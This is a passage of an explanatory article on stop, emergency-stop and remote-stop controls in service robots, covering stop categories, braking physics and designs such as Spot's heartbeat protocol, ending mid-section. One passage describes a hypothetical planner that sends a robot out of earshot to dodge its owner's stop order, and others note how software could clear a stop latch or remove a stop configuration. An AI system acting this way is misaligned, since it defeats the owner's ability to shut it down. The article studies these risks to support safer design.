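# Override and shutdown controls in service robots, and whether a robot can ignore them

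## Service robots and the reasons for fitting stop controls

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as vacuuming a floor, carrying a takeaway meal along a pavement or bringing linen to a hospital ward. Makers usually provide a way for a person to stop the robot, such as a red button on the casing or a command sent from an office in another city. These controls can fail because a Wi-Fi connection drops, because a legged robot would topple if its motors lost power or, in the most extreme case, because software acts to keep itself running.

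The usual definitions come from *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered parts and a degree of autonomy, which is the ability to do intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A service robot performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use. ISO classes medical robots separately, so the linen cart counts as a service robot but a surgical robot does not. The operator is the person whose role is to start, monitor and stop the robot's operation. In a home or on a street that role is less fixed, and the operator is whoever has the right to give the robot orders at that moment, on the spot or from a distance.

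### Three robots

The robot vacuum represents the mass market. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, compared with almost 250,000 professional service robots and about 7,000 humanoids taller than 140 centimetres. The figures come from 238 suppliers and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true totals are presumably higher. A robot vacuum is a low disc on wheels, typically with a button or two on top and a phone app. It weighs a few kilograms, so its owner can pick it up if the controls fail to stop it.

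A wheeled delivery robot is harder to pick up, and its operator is usually somewhere else. The American company Serve Robotics runs such machines on pavements at walking speed. Its *Safety & Privacy* says the robots have collision avoidance, emergency braking and several levels of backup, and that police and fire crews are offered a plan for dealing with a robot during an incident. The company also says it puts a customer service number on the casing in raised lettering and braille. In a video from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a speaker for a delivery fleet says that when a tree blocks the pavement, the robot halts and alerts remote operators, who help it choose a way round. The speaker puts autonomous operation at over 99 per cent, with people monitoring throughout.

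The two-legged home robot, such as 1X's NEO, is the rarest of the three. The company's product page, *NEO*, lists a height of 5 feet 6 inches (168 centimetres), a weight of 66 pounds (30 kilograms) and a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. The robot does chores using an AI model that takes in images and language, and converses using a built-in large language model. The owner gives orders by voice or phone, and can also pilot the robot from anywhere with a virtual-reality headset. For chores NEO does not know, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely.

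1X priced NEO at $20,000 and planned the first deliveries, mainly in the United States, for 2026. Merritt (2026) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that the robot still needs help. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO, with a human pilot controlling every movement, took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Falls therefore matter for NEO in a way they do not for a robot vacuum. 1X's specification lists soft padding, covered joints and low-inertia drives as safety features. These make a collision hurt less but do not stop the robot, though a product page is not where one would look for stop controls.

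The people who need to use the stop control also differ. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) distinguishes consumer from professional robots by training: anyone can set up and safely operate a consumer robot, while a professional one needs a trained operator. The vacuum is a consumer robot, and a home humanoid must be one too if ordinary families are to use it. The humanoid's stop control therefore has to make sense to someone who is frightened and has never read the manual. The delivery robot counts as professional, but its trained operator may be miles away when a passer-by needs to stop it.

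### From an order to a moving wheel

Suppose the owner tells the home robot to take a cup to the kitchen. The planner, the part of the software that chooses what the robot does next, breaks the order into steps: find the cup, grasp it, walk, put it down. In a machine like NEO, the planner is an AI model. In a robot vacuum, it may be just a routine for covering the floor. Motion control then turns each step into targets for individual motors, such as how far and how fast a knee should bend, and corrects them many times a second as the body sways. Electronic drives feed current from the battery to the motors. Without that current, the motors cannot produce force, regardless of what the software commands.

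The safety controller is a separate, simpler computer or circuit outside this chain. It monitors a few signals, such as a stop button, a bumper and the speed, and can brake the motors or cut their power regardless of the planner's output. Some robots have no separate safety controller, and on a cheap machine a single processor may do everything.

ISO's vocabulary uses one term, "control system", for all of this, including both logic and power control. That term is too broad for explaining how a robot stops, because much depends on where the stop command enters the chain. A command from a phone app may have to pass through the home router, the maker's server, the robot's radio and its main computer before it reaches the wheels. A button wired to the safety controller skips nearly all of these parts, so it can still work if any of the skipped parts fails.

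### Kinds of intervention

People use "stop" to mean several different things. One is a pause, which interrupts the task and leaves the robot ready to carry on. For example, according to *After Operation Completion*, a manual page from the Chinese humanoid maker Fourier, pressing "Stand" on the remote controller halts the robot's movement and puts it in a standing mode.

An emergency stop is a stronger measure. A person starts it with a single action, it takes priority over all other functions, and it holds until someone resets it. Fourier tells users to press the emergency stop button if the robot moves abnormally or seems likely to fall, if there is an electrical fault, and before taking the robot apart. Rainbow Robotics, which makes a legged robot called RBQ, warns against using the button for everyday stopping, because repeated use can add risk by making the robot lose its controlled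 stability. After pressing it, the user has to twist the button back, restore the robot's posture and find the cause before operating the robot again.

Power-off shuts down the whole machine, including its computers, and Fourier gives it a procedure separate from the emergency stop. A recall is a remote order to stop the task and return to a set place, such as a charging dock or a depot. (It is unrelated to a manufacturer's recall of a defective product.) A recall requires the most from the robot of all these orders, because the robot has to keep navigating to carry it out. This makes it useful for moving a robot that is in the way, but of little use if the navigation has gone wrong.

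Permanent disabling means that the robot will not run again, for instance because someone has removed essential parts or permanently erased its software. Unlike in all the cases above, no reset follows.

Designers want every kind of stop to leave the robot in a safe state, where its position, load and loss of power endanger no one. A robot vacuum can stop safely almost anywhere on the floor, but a two-legged robot on a staircase is harder to stop safely.

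### Why collision avoidance does not replace a stop control

A robot with good sensors already stops for obstacles, so a separate stop control for people can seem redundant. In many factories, a fence keeps workers away from the robot. Service robots cannot be fenced off because they require close interaction and physical contact with people, as ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) recognizes. Their sensors must therefore provide much of the protection that a fence would.

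Collision avoidance relies on the software's model of the robot's surroundings, which includes a map, a list of nearby objects and an estimate of where each one is heading. If a glass door is missing from the model, the robot does not slow down for it, but a person standing in the hallway can see the door and press the stop control. If her command went to the same software, and the software halted the robot only when its model showed a reason to, the robot would keep moving toward the door. The stop control must therefore work regardless of what the model shows.

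In a hypothetical robot, collision avoidance fails once in 10,000 encounters and the stop control fails once in 1,000 presses. If the two failures are independent and someone always presses the control in time, both fail together once in 10 million encounters. If a single software fault causes both failures, they occur together once in 10,000 encounters, and the stop control adds no protection.

Mala Bhargava, a technology columnist writing in Mint from a consumer's point of view, wants robots to have a physical switch that cuts power to movement and works without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot "wanting to comply". She describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and thrashed about until staff pinned it down to switch it off. She gives no source for this anecdote, but the case for an independent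 switch does not depend on it.

An independent stop button on the casing needs someone within reach, and a delivery robot three streets away has only strangers near it. A control that bypasses the robot's model of its surroundings also bypasses accurate information, such as the fact that the robot is halfway down the stairs carrying a pan of soup. If someone presses the button at a bad moment, a simple circuit will still cut the power.

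### How a stop command can fail

A robot may keep moving after a user orders it to stop. Three different faults can cause this, and they all look the same to the user, who may say that the robot ignored her. A repair for one fault may not fix the others.

A robot may keep running after its owner tries to stop it because the command never reached it, not because it refused. For example, if the router is restarting when the owner taps "stop" in the app, a robot vacuum heading for spilt milk will carry on and spread it across the kitchen. A voice command can also be lost in a noisy room. Designers can address this by putting a stop control on the robot itself or by making the robot halt automatically when it loses its connection.

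A robot may receive a stop command but not obey it, because its software gives something else priority or because it cannot stop safely. For example, a remote operator might order a delivery robot to stop while it is crossing a road. If its software ranks clearing the road above the order, the robot will continue to the far kerb. That could well be the better outcome, but the operator did not choose it. Conflicting orders raise a similar problem, and ISO's draft standard has a separate clause for robots with several command devices.

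Sometimes a robot keeps moving after an emergency stop for purely mechanical reasons. According to Rainbow Robotics, the emergency button in the RBQ app cuts power to all motors, but the legs do not lock by themselves, so the robot can still slide on a slope, on stairs or on a slippery floor. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* explains that the push button on the robot's back makes the joints resist motion and accept no commands, and that the robot may sink to the ground under its own weight. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a stop that halts the drive motors but keeps their torque, so that the robot stays put on a slope. All of these are called emergency stops, and engineers sort the differences into stop categories. ISO's draft lists "power failure or shutdown" among the hazards that a designer has to deal with.

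A robot's planner can work against a stop command if it rates plans only by how much of the task gets done. Suppose a home robot has been told to fold the laundry before guests arrive at six, and at half past five its owner wants some quiet and is about to tell it to stop. A planner that rates plans only by the number of shirts folded will give a low rating to any plan that includes a stop, so it may choose one in which the robot takes the basket to a far bedroom, out of earshot. To do this, the planner must be able to predict the stop order and how the robot's actions affect whether that order gets through. It doesn't need malice or a fear of being switched off. An ordinary robot vacuum can't plan this way, because its routine for covering the floor includes no model of the owner pressing the stop button.

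The laundry case is hypothetical, and only experiments can show how readily real planners behave this way. A button that cuts power to the motors would still stop such a robot if the owner could reach it. Researchers call a planner corrigible if it does not hinder her from reaching the button and leaves the button working.

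## What happens inside a robot when it is stopped

A robot keeps moving after someone presses its stop button, because several parts have to act one after another to halt it. A wheeled robot then usually stays where it stopped, but a two-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

### From the button to the motors

An emergency stop button is a switch with a mechanical catch. Pushing it opens electrical contacts, and the catch keeps them open until someone twists or pulls the button back out. The robot can normally move only while current flows through these contacts. A torn wire or a loose plug interrupts the current just as pressing the button does, so such damage stops the robot instead of leaving it running with a button that doesn't work. Many machines have two of these circuits, and the safety controller compares them. If only one opens, a contact has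 probably stuck, and the controller still stops the machine.

The safety controller then brakes the motors. An electric motor can do much of the braking itself. If the drive connects the motor's windings together, the turning motor acts as a generator, and the current it produces resists the rotation. This resistance fades as the motor slows, so it can't hold up a raised arm. Joints that carry weight may therefore also have a mechanical brake, usually one that an electromagnet holds open and a spring closes when the power fails.

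The last step is to remove power from the motors. A relay can disconnect them from the battery, or the drive can use a function called safe torque off, which keeps the drive's electronics on but blocks the electrical pulses that make the motor turn. Some robots go straight to this step without braking first.

Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a wheeled robot with an emergency management unit that stops the motors when someone presses the button on the rear panel, when a motor controller reports a fault such as a sudden spike in torque, or when the onboard computer stops communicating with the unit. The gamepad and the web interface stop the robot by signaling the computer to end that communication. This is a sensible design because a computer crash also stops the robot. However, a software fault could leave the computer sending its regular messages but no longer handling requests,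 in which case the gamepad would do nothing, though the button would still work.

### Holding the stop, and releasing it

Once someone stops a robot, it must not start moving again on its own. Suppose a scarf gets wound round a wheel, and the owner presses the stop button and kneels down to cut it free. If the robot set off again because its planner still had a delivery to finish, the wheel could injure her fingers.

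*Safety of machinery* (2015), ISO's standard for emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires the stop to be available at all times. Once it has been used, no start command may take effect on whatever it has stopped until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must only make a restart possible, not start the machine, so the owner has to give a separate start command before the robot moves.

The owner of a Husarion robot can choose how its stop latch clears with a three-setting switch inside the casing. In the strictest setting, a command from the onboard computer can clear the latch only after someone releases the stop button by hand, or presses and releases it if something else triggered the stop. By default, the command alone is enough. In the loosest setting, the latch clears by itself as soon as the fault is gone or someone releases the button.

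The choice of setting matters to anyone worried about software working against a stop. The computer's reset command fails as long as the button stays pressed in. But if the owner stopped the robot from the gamepad, the default setting requires no physical action before a restart, so any program with access to the reset command could send it. An ordinary planner has that access only if a developer grants it, and probably has no use for it. Still, the strict setting is the better choice for a designer who wants a stop to hold against the robot's own software.

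Husarion also offers an option to cut power to the whole robot, but warns that the owner then has no control over it until it has restarted. In the strict setting, a restart may be the only way to recover.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Engineers sort stops by what happens to the motors' power. The categories come from IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), a standard for the electrical equipment of machines from the International Electrotechnical Commission, also known as IEC 60204-1. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* has them in short form:

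- Category 0 cuts power to the motors at once. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop, because nothing steers how the machine comes to rest.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes and cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 brakes in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards.

A category 0 stop is fine for a robot vacuum, since friction stops it within a few centimetres. A delivery robot on a steep pavement could roll away after a category 0 stop unless it has mechanical brakes. In a category 1 stop, the robot brakes before the power is cut, but it still needs something to hold it on the slope afterwards.

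Under ISO's rule, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three categories in the American standard NFPA 79 but treats emergency stops as category 1, which is narrower than ISO's rule. Neither allows category 2 for an emergency stop. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, category 2 is only for changing the operating mode, not for stopping in danger. This is presumably because it leaves the motors powered, so they can start moving again if the drive or the software has a fault. The ROBOTIS stop that keeps torque on the drive motors on a slope therefore looks more like category 2, although its maker calls it an emergency stop.

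During a category 1 stop, the motors still have power while the robot brakes, and on many robots the ordinary motion software does the braking. If that software caused the problem, the braking may go wrong too. Drive makers address this by limiting the braking time. In SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*, safe torque off corresponds to category 0, and a function called SS1-t corresponds to category 1. The "t" stands for time, because SS1-t gives the drive a fixed interval to brake and then removes the torque, whether or not the motor has stopped. If the interval is one second, software that is faulty or ignores the stop command can keep the robot moving under power for at most one second.

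### Stops that sensors trigger

Most of a robot's safety-related stops are automatic. A laser scanner detects a leg in front of the robot, or a bumper touches a chair, and the safety controller stops the motors. Engineers call this a protective stop. ABB's manual for an industrial robot controller, which ManualsLib hosts as *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes separate inputs for protective stops, including inputs for devices that detect a person's presence. Some of these inputs work only while the robot runs automatically, and others also work while someone is steering it by hand.

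A protective stop can use the same brakes and relay as an emergency stop, but the two differ in what triggers them and what ends them. A delivery robot would make little progress if a person had to reset it after every pedestrian, so designers often let it resume from a protective stop once the path is clear. An emergency stop must not end this way, even if the sensors detect a clear path.

ISO also calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids designers to use it in place of other protection. A robot that relies on frightened people to press a button in time is poorly safeguarded, even if the button works perfectly.

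Makers don't always distinguish between the terms. Husarion uses "E-stop" for a press of the button and also for the automatic stops that follow a motor fault or a loss of communication with the computer. A log entry reading "E-stop" therefore doesn't show whether a person pressed the button.

### How far the robot travels first

A robot that receives a stop command still covers some ground. It moves at full speed until the brakes act, and then it slows down. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the rate at which it loses speed, the stopping distance is

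*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A robot moving at 1 m/s, a brisk indoor pace, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m while they do, or 0.7 m in all. Another half second of delay, perhaps because the command has to pass through a phone app and a distant server, increases the total to 1.2 m with the same brakes, which is far enough to reach a toddler standing a metre away.

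The delay in the formula starts when the person presses the button. If she first has to notice the danger and take two steps to reach the button, the robot keeps moving during that time too. At 1 m/s, two seconds of human delay add 2 m to the distance it travels, far more than any improvement to the brakes could remove.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 1.4 m/s, the walking speed that 1X lists for NEO, the same delay and braking give a stopping distance of almost 1.3 m. Racing robots need much more room, though nobody would run a home robot at their speeds. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, an average of 10.6 m/s. Even with braking of 3 m/s², a robot moving at that speed would need about 21 m to stop. PetaPixel's *The Most Hilarious Bloopers From the Robot Games in China* (2026) notes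 that the humanoids struggled to slow down after the finish. ifeng's *运动会名场面！一机器人高速过弯刹不住撞上配电箱* (2026) reports that during a warm-up for the same games, a humanoid failed to brake at a bend, ran into a padded electrical cabinet and fell with sparks coming from its waist.

Stronger brakes help only up to a point, because a tall robot tips over if it brakes too hard. For a rigid body, the maximum deceleration is roughly *a* = *gb*/*h*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *b* is its horizontal distance from the front edge of the feet or wheels. With the centre of mass 0.9 m up and 0.15 m behind the toes, the limit is about 1.6 m/s². A legged robot can brake harder than this by stepping forward or leaning back, but only if its motors and software are working.

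### Why cutting power is unsafe for a robot on legs

Most humanoids need motor power to stand, and without it their knees give way. A humanoid that stays standing after being told to stop is therefore, in electrical terms, in a category 2 stop, the only kind that doesn't count as an emergency stop.

A 70 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m in a fall releases about 550 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.8). Friction in the joints absorbs some of that energy, and a person underneath would not take all of the rest. But the same robot walking at 1 m/s has only 35 joules of kinetic energy, so someone who cuts the power to save a child from a slow collision may replace a 35-joule collision with a 550-joule fall. Lighter robots release less energy when they fall. NEO, which weighs 30 kg, would release about 235 joules over the same drop.

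The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop in which the robot crouches, kneels or sits before it loses power. If the 70 kg robot lowers its centre of mass until only 0.3 m of the drop remains, the final collapse releases about 200 joules. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has a similar stop level that lets it settle on the floor before the power is cut.

However, crouching takes perhaps a second or two, and it needs floor space, charged batteries and working balance software. On a staircase there may be no good place to crouch. If the robot is thrashing because its balance software has failed, that software can't be relied on to make it crouch. The designer then has to choose between a possible fall and continued motion under power. A deadline, as in SS1-t, settles the choice by cutting power after a set time and letting the robot fall if it hasn't finished crouching. Falling remains the last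 resort, and good design makes falls rarer and shorter.

Researchers have not agreed on how a humanoid should fall. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that a group of more than 60 people at the engineers' association IEEE asked for measurable stability criteria and standards for what a robot does when it falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, lists control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls among recent research trends.

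### How Agility changed the stops on Digit

Digit, a two-legged robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, moves boxes in warehouses. It is an industrial robot, not a service robot, but the company has published an unusually frank history of Digit's stop controls, and a home humanoid is subject to the same physics.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that up to the third generation of Digit, the robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication between the two failed, Digit fell over. The controller presumably followed the usual rule of treating a lost signal as a danger and cutting power. That rule is sound for a conveyor belt, but on a biped it means that any radio fault can cause a fall.

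Agility next put the safety controller on board the robot. It is a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer of the kind that runs factory machinery, and it can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. The company also introduced category 1 stops, in which Digit comes to a controlled stop before its power shuts off. Digit stops this way if it loses communication. Staff at the customer's site got a control pendant, a handheld box they can use to intervene.

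Even so, Agility did not consider this enough to let people work next to the robot. Its deployed Digits work behind physical barriers whenever their motion or a possible fall could endanger staff. The company wants its fifth generation to work without barriers by keeping a safe distance from people, which requires sensors and software that detect humans reliably.

This is the company's own account, in a text that presents safety as its commercial advantage, and it includes no figures for how often Digit fell before or after the changes. The admission about the external controller is still credible, because the company had little to gain from including it in marketing. Even with an onboard safety controller, controlled stops and trained customers, the company used barriers to keep people away from the robot, and a family kitchen has no barriers or trained staff.

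Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, was harsher about the industry as a whole. At a trade show covered by Tech Briefs (2025), she complained that humanoid makers lacked even the basic big red button that brings a robot to a stop. This isn't literally true of all of them, since the Fourier manual tells users when to press such a button. Her complaint makes more sense if she meant that a button that makes a humanoid collapse doesn't stop it in the way people expect. An ISO standard for robots that balance actively is still in preparation.

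### When the robot is holding something

A stop can also go wrong because of what the robot is holding. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dancing humanoid that pulled a student into an unplanned hug at a university sports meet in Xi'an in 2026. Staff had to pull the robot away. The effect of a category 0 stop would have depended on the robot's joints. If they turn freely without power, the arms go limp and the student can push them aside, though the robot may then sag against her with much of its weight. If the gears are hard to turn from outside, or if spring brakes close to keep raised arms from dropping, the arms stay locked around her.

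ISO 13850 requires in general terms that an emergency stop not impair other protective functions, and gives the release of trapped people as an example. The stop can also include reversing the motion, so a robot could open its arms a little before it loses power. A lever that releases the brakes by hand would also help, provided that someone nearby knows where it is.

A robot holding a pan of hot oil should keep its grip when it is stopped. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it. The magnet may have to stay on during an emergency stop because the piece could otherwise come loose. Similarly, a robot's hand could keep its power while the arms and legs lose theirs. Designers can get this wrong with a single setting. On Husarion's robot, one switch determines whether the emergency stop also turns off a power supply for the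 user's own equipment. If it does, a gripper on that supply might open and drop its load.

But if the hand is holding a finger instead of a pan, it should let go, and a simple circuit can't tell the two apart. A possible compromise is a hand that keeps its present grip without squeezing harder, and that a person can prise open with moderate force. This would hold a pan and probably not break a finger, although the grip would still hurt.

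A robot holding a heavy self-closing door for a wheelchair user should stay where it is with its motors on. Cutting the power would let the door swing shut on the person, and a collapsed humanoid would also block the way out, so a pause command would be better here. Yet under ISO 13850, a person deciding whether to press the emergency stop shouldn't have to consider the effects first. This is reasonable, because frightened people don't weigh alternatives. The designer must therefore consider the effects beforehand for every load and posture the robot is likely to have, which is a very long list for a general-purpose home robot.

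### Who can reach the switch

All of this depends on someone being able to reach the button. Husarion's is on the rear panel, which is convenient for a developer walking behind the robot but harder to reach for someone the robot has cornered by driving forwards. A chest button on a humanoid is easy to see but is within range of its moving arms. The student in Xi'an might not have been able to free a hand to press one. A wheelchair user or a child may not be able to reach a button at an adult's shoulder height, but if the button is low enough for children to reach, they will also press it for fun.

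Additional buttons on a wall or a pendant solve some of these problems, but people need to know what each button stops, which ISO calls its span of control. Normally one button stops the whole machine, but it may stop part of a machine or a group of machines, as long as people can recognize which. In a hospital corridor with three identical linen carts, a button that stops only one needs a clear label. A portable button also has to show whether it is working. The new edition of the standard for latching buttons, IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), has rules for illuminated buttons that indicate whether they are active.

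The incident at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, which the Mint columnist used to argue for a physical switch, shows the problem in its simplest form. The report closest to the event, RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), was published on 20 August and relies on a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. It says that a visitor filmed a humanoid collapsing at an exhibitor's stand and rolling about on the floor, and that staff tried and failed to quieten it. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) adds that the robot had "reportedly" lost its remote connection before the fall, and that several engineers tried to restrain it but seemed unable to power it down at once. According to Báo Lâm Đồng's *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), they held it down instead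 of using a remote or emergency cut-off. Only the Mint column says they pinned it down to switch it off.

These accounts seem to come from footage that circulated online, and none of them names the maker or quotes anyone who worked on the robot. The footage shows the fall and the struggle, but the lost connection is hearsay, and RIA Novosti doesn't mention it. It is also unclear whether the robot had an emergency stop that the staff couldn't reach, one that didn't work, or none. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) notes that the available reports attribute the incident to a technical malfunction, not to a robot acting on its own. A plausible cause is that the balance software kept sending corrections meant for an upright body while the robot lay on its back, but nobody has confirmed this.

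A category 0 stop would have been right for a robot in that position. It had already fallen, so cutting the power could no longer make it topple, and only its flailing limbs were dangerous. But a stop button would have been hard to reach. One between the shoulder blades would have been underneath the robot, and staff would have had to reach between the arms to press one on the chest. A handheld remote stop would have let staff avoid grappling with the robot, unless it used the same radio link that had reportedly just failed. In that case, only an automatic stop triggered by the loss of the link would have helped.

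## Remote stop and recall commands, and what happens when the link fails

The staff at the Beijing stand could physically reach the robot. If a delivery robot is wedged under a café table two miles from its depot, the operator can use a remote stop to halt it without a stranger's help, but only if the link is working.

### Why makers fit remote stops

A remote stop lets operators halt a robot that is too far away or too dangerous to approach. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot works at disaster sites with high radiation, according to the company's *Robot Connectivity in Complex Environments*, and its operators can follow it from anywhere through web software called Orbit. It is also hard to maintain a connection at such sites, so the robots that most need a remote stop often have the worst reception.

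A remote stop also helps when one fault affects many robots. Suppose an update gives 300 delivery robots a map that omits a flight of steps. Sending people to press the stop button on each one would take all day, while a single command to the whole fleet takes seconds. A mistaken command would halt all 300 just as quickly, including any in the middle of a road.

An operator can recall a robot that has strayed. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* mention a sample program that uses Orbit to send a robot back to its dock, with an option to skip initialization if the robot already has its position on the map. Recall depends on navigation, so it may fail if the robot is lost, and it doesn't help if a thief has loaded the robot into a van. The owner then wants to immobilize the robot, but the command may not reach it in a van or cellar without reception.

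There is some evidence that ways to stop AI systems are often missing. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI systems and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part was mostly technical for physical harm and for AI systems that act by themselves, and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harm. Two language models coded the incidents, few of which can have involved service robots, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

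### Stopping on command or stopping on silence

A designer can build a remote stop in two ways. In one, the robot keeps moving until it receives a stop command. If the link is dead when the operator presses the button, the robot keeps moving, because it can't distinguish a lost command from one that was never sent.

In the other design, the operator's device sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals, and the robot moves only as long as these messages keep arriving. If the tablet's battery dies or the robot walks behind a steel door, the messages no longer arrive and the robot stops. The emergency stop circuit works the same way, in that a torn wire has the same effect as pressing the button. This design also deals with the thief's van, since the robot stops when it is out of range.

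The drawback is that every network failure stops the robot, even when the robot itself is working properly. Agility's Digit used to fall over when it lost contact with its external safety controller. If one server sends the heartbeats for a whole fleet, a crash of that server stops every robot.

The designer can make such stops rarer by letting the robot miss a few heartbeats before it reacts. If the device sends *N* heartbeats an hour, each goes missing with probability *p*, and the robot stops after *k* missing in a row, then the number of needless stops per hour is roughly

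*N*(1 − *p*)*p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

At two heartbeats a second, *N* is 7,200. On a poor network that loses one message in twenty, a robot that stops after two missing heartbeats in a row will stop needlessly about 17 times an hour. If it waits for four, that drops to about once a day, but it takes two seconds to react to a dead link instead of one. At 1 m/s, it travels an extra metre before reacting.

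The formula makes real networks look more reliable than they are, because it treats each lost message as independent. Real losses tend to cluster, for example when the robot enters a lift and receives nothing for half a minute. No sensible timeout is long enough to cover that. A longer timeout prevents stops caused by isolated lost messages, but for longer outages the designer has to decide what the robot should do when the timeout expires.

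A designer can use both methods at once. A stop command gives the fastest reaction while the link works, and the loss of the heartbeat stops the robot when the link fails.

### How Spot's remote stop works

Spot combines them, and Boston Dynamics has published the messages involved, so it is a good example. The company's *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) lists home environments among the prohibited uses, and gives the robot's weight as 32.7 kg and its top speed as 1.6 m/s.

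Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that depends on heartbeats, which are periodic signals from devices called endpoints, such as the operator's tablet. The robot and its endpoints must complete three steps before the motors can start.

The first is configuration, in which a program sends the robot the exact number of endpoints to expect, with a role and a timeout for each. A new configuration erases all earlier registrations, and the robot then behaves as if someone had ordered an immediate stop.

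Each device then registers for one of the roles. In the simplest set-up, a single tablet sends the configuration and then registers for the only role in it.

After that, the endpoints check in repeatedly for as long as the robot runs. Each check-in is called a heartbeat. The robot sends a number, called the challenge, and the endpoint must return its one's complement, which is the same number with every binary digit flipped. For example, the correct response to 10110010 would be 01001101, though actual challenges have 64 digits. The robot's reply contains a new challenge for the next check-in. The first check-in has no challenge to answer, so it produces an error message that programmers can ignore.

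A wrong response doesn't reset the timer. If a tablet freezes but its radio keeps repeating the last message, the robot receives an outdated answer each time, so the timer runs out and the robot stops. If the tablet only had to send "I'm here", the repeated message would keep resetting the timer.

Each check-in also carries a stop level. CUT removes motor power immediately, much like a category 0 stop. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes Spot try to stop and sit down before losing motor power, which is closer to category 1. NONE allows the motors to run but does not switch them on. If endpoints send different levels, the most restrictive one applies, according to Boston Dynamics' *Protocol Documentation*. If the tablet sends NONE and a supervisor's laptop sends CUT, Spot has no motor power, and the person holding the tablet can't restore it.

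The service allows motor power only when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The robot has a valid configuration.
2. Every endpoint in the configuration has registered.
3. Every registered endpoint has checked in with the level NONE.
4. No endpoint has gone longer than its timeout since its last check-in.

According to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, the overall level defaults to CUT until every required endpoint on this list has registered and set its level to NONE. If someone forgets to connect a required laptop, the robot stays on the floor, which is annoying but harmless.

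When a timeout expires, Spot tries to reach a safe state, such as by sitting down. Its power is then cut at a second deadline, usually three to four seconds later by default, whatever the robot is doing. This delay serves the same purpose as the fixed braking time in an industrial drive.

Motion commands also expire. In *Robot Services*, Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the program fails. If the link fails, a Spot steered by hand this way probably stops moving well before its stop timer runs out. A Spot repeating a recorded inspection round doesn't need a steady stream of commands, so the timer matters much more.

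### How loose the settings can be

How much protection this gives depends on the timeout, which the owner chooses. For the one endpoint that the robot's firmware checks, Boston Dynamics sets a maximum of 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Spot's battery typically lasts 90 minutes, so a robot walking at 1 m/s could cover up to 5.4 km and run out of power more than 16 hours before the timer expired. A timeout that long gives no protection against a broken link, although an explicit stop command still works while the link is up.

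Up to software version 3.2, Spot wouldn't power its motors unless somebody had set up the stop service properly. Since version 3.3, the robot can run without it, and a configuration with no endpoints is valid. A university lab may well set stricter rules than the maker. UW Robot Learning (2023) requires the tablet to be set up for the emergency stop even when something else is controlling Spot, and requires at least two people to be present for outdoor tests.

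The change makes sense for an inspection robot that walks the same route every night through a plant with patchy Wi-Fi, because a strict timeout would leave it sitting on the floor much of the time. But the old rule protected owners who had never thought about the question, and the new one lets an owner leave out the software stop altogether. Spot can also have hardware emergency stops, any one of which keeps the motors from powering on, so a robot running without the software service may still have a stop.

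Whether software can work against a stop depends partly on who can change these settings and when. The protocol doesn't allow an endpoint to be deregistered while the motors are on. It also lists an error for setting a new configuration with the motors running, but according to the more general guide, doing so cuts the power abruptly. The two descriptions may belong to different versions. Either way, a program can't remove the operator's stop unnoticed while the robot is walking. It could do so while the robot is sitting with its motors off, if it had permission to change the configuration.

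### Doing things in stages

Cutting power isn't always the best response when check-ins stop, and Boston Dynamics' newer *Keepalive Service* for Spot offers more options. A program gives the robot one or more policies, each a list of actions with times attached. A timer starts when the program adds the policy, and each check-in resets it to zero. If the check-ins stop, the robot takes the listed actions in order at their set times.

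Boston Dynamics gives a four-step example. The distances below assume the robot was walking in a straight line at 1 m/s when the link failed, kept going, then turned straight around and continued at the same speed.

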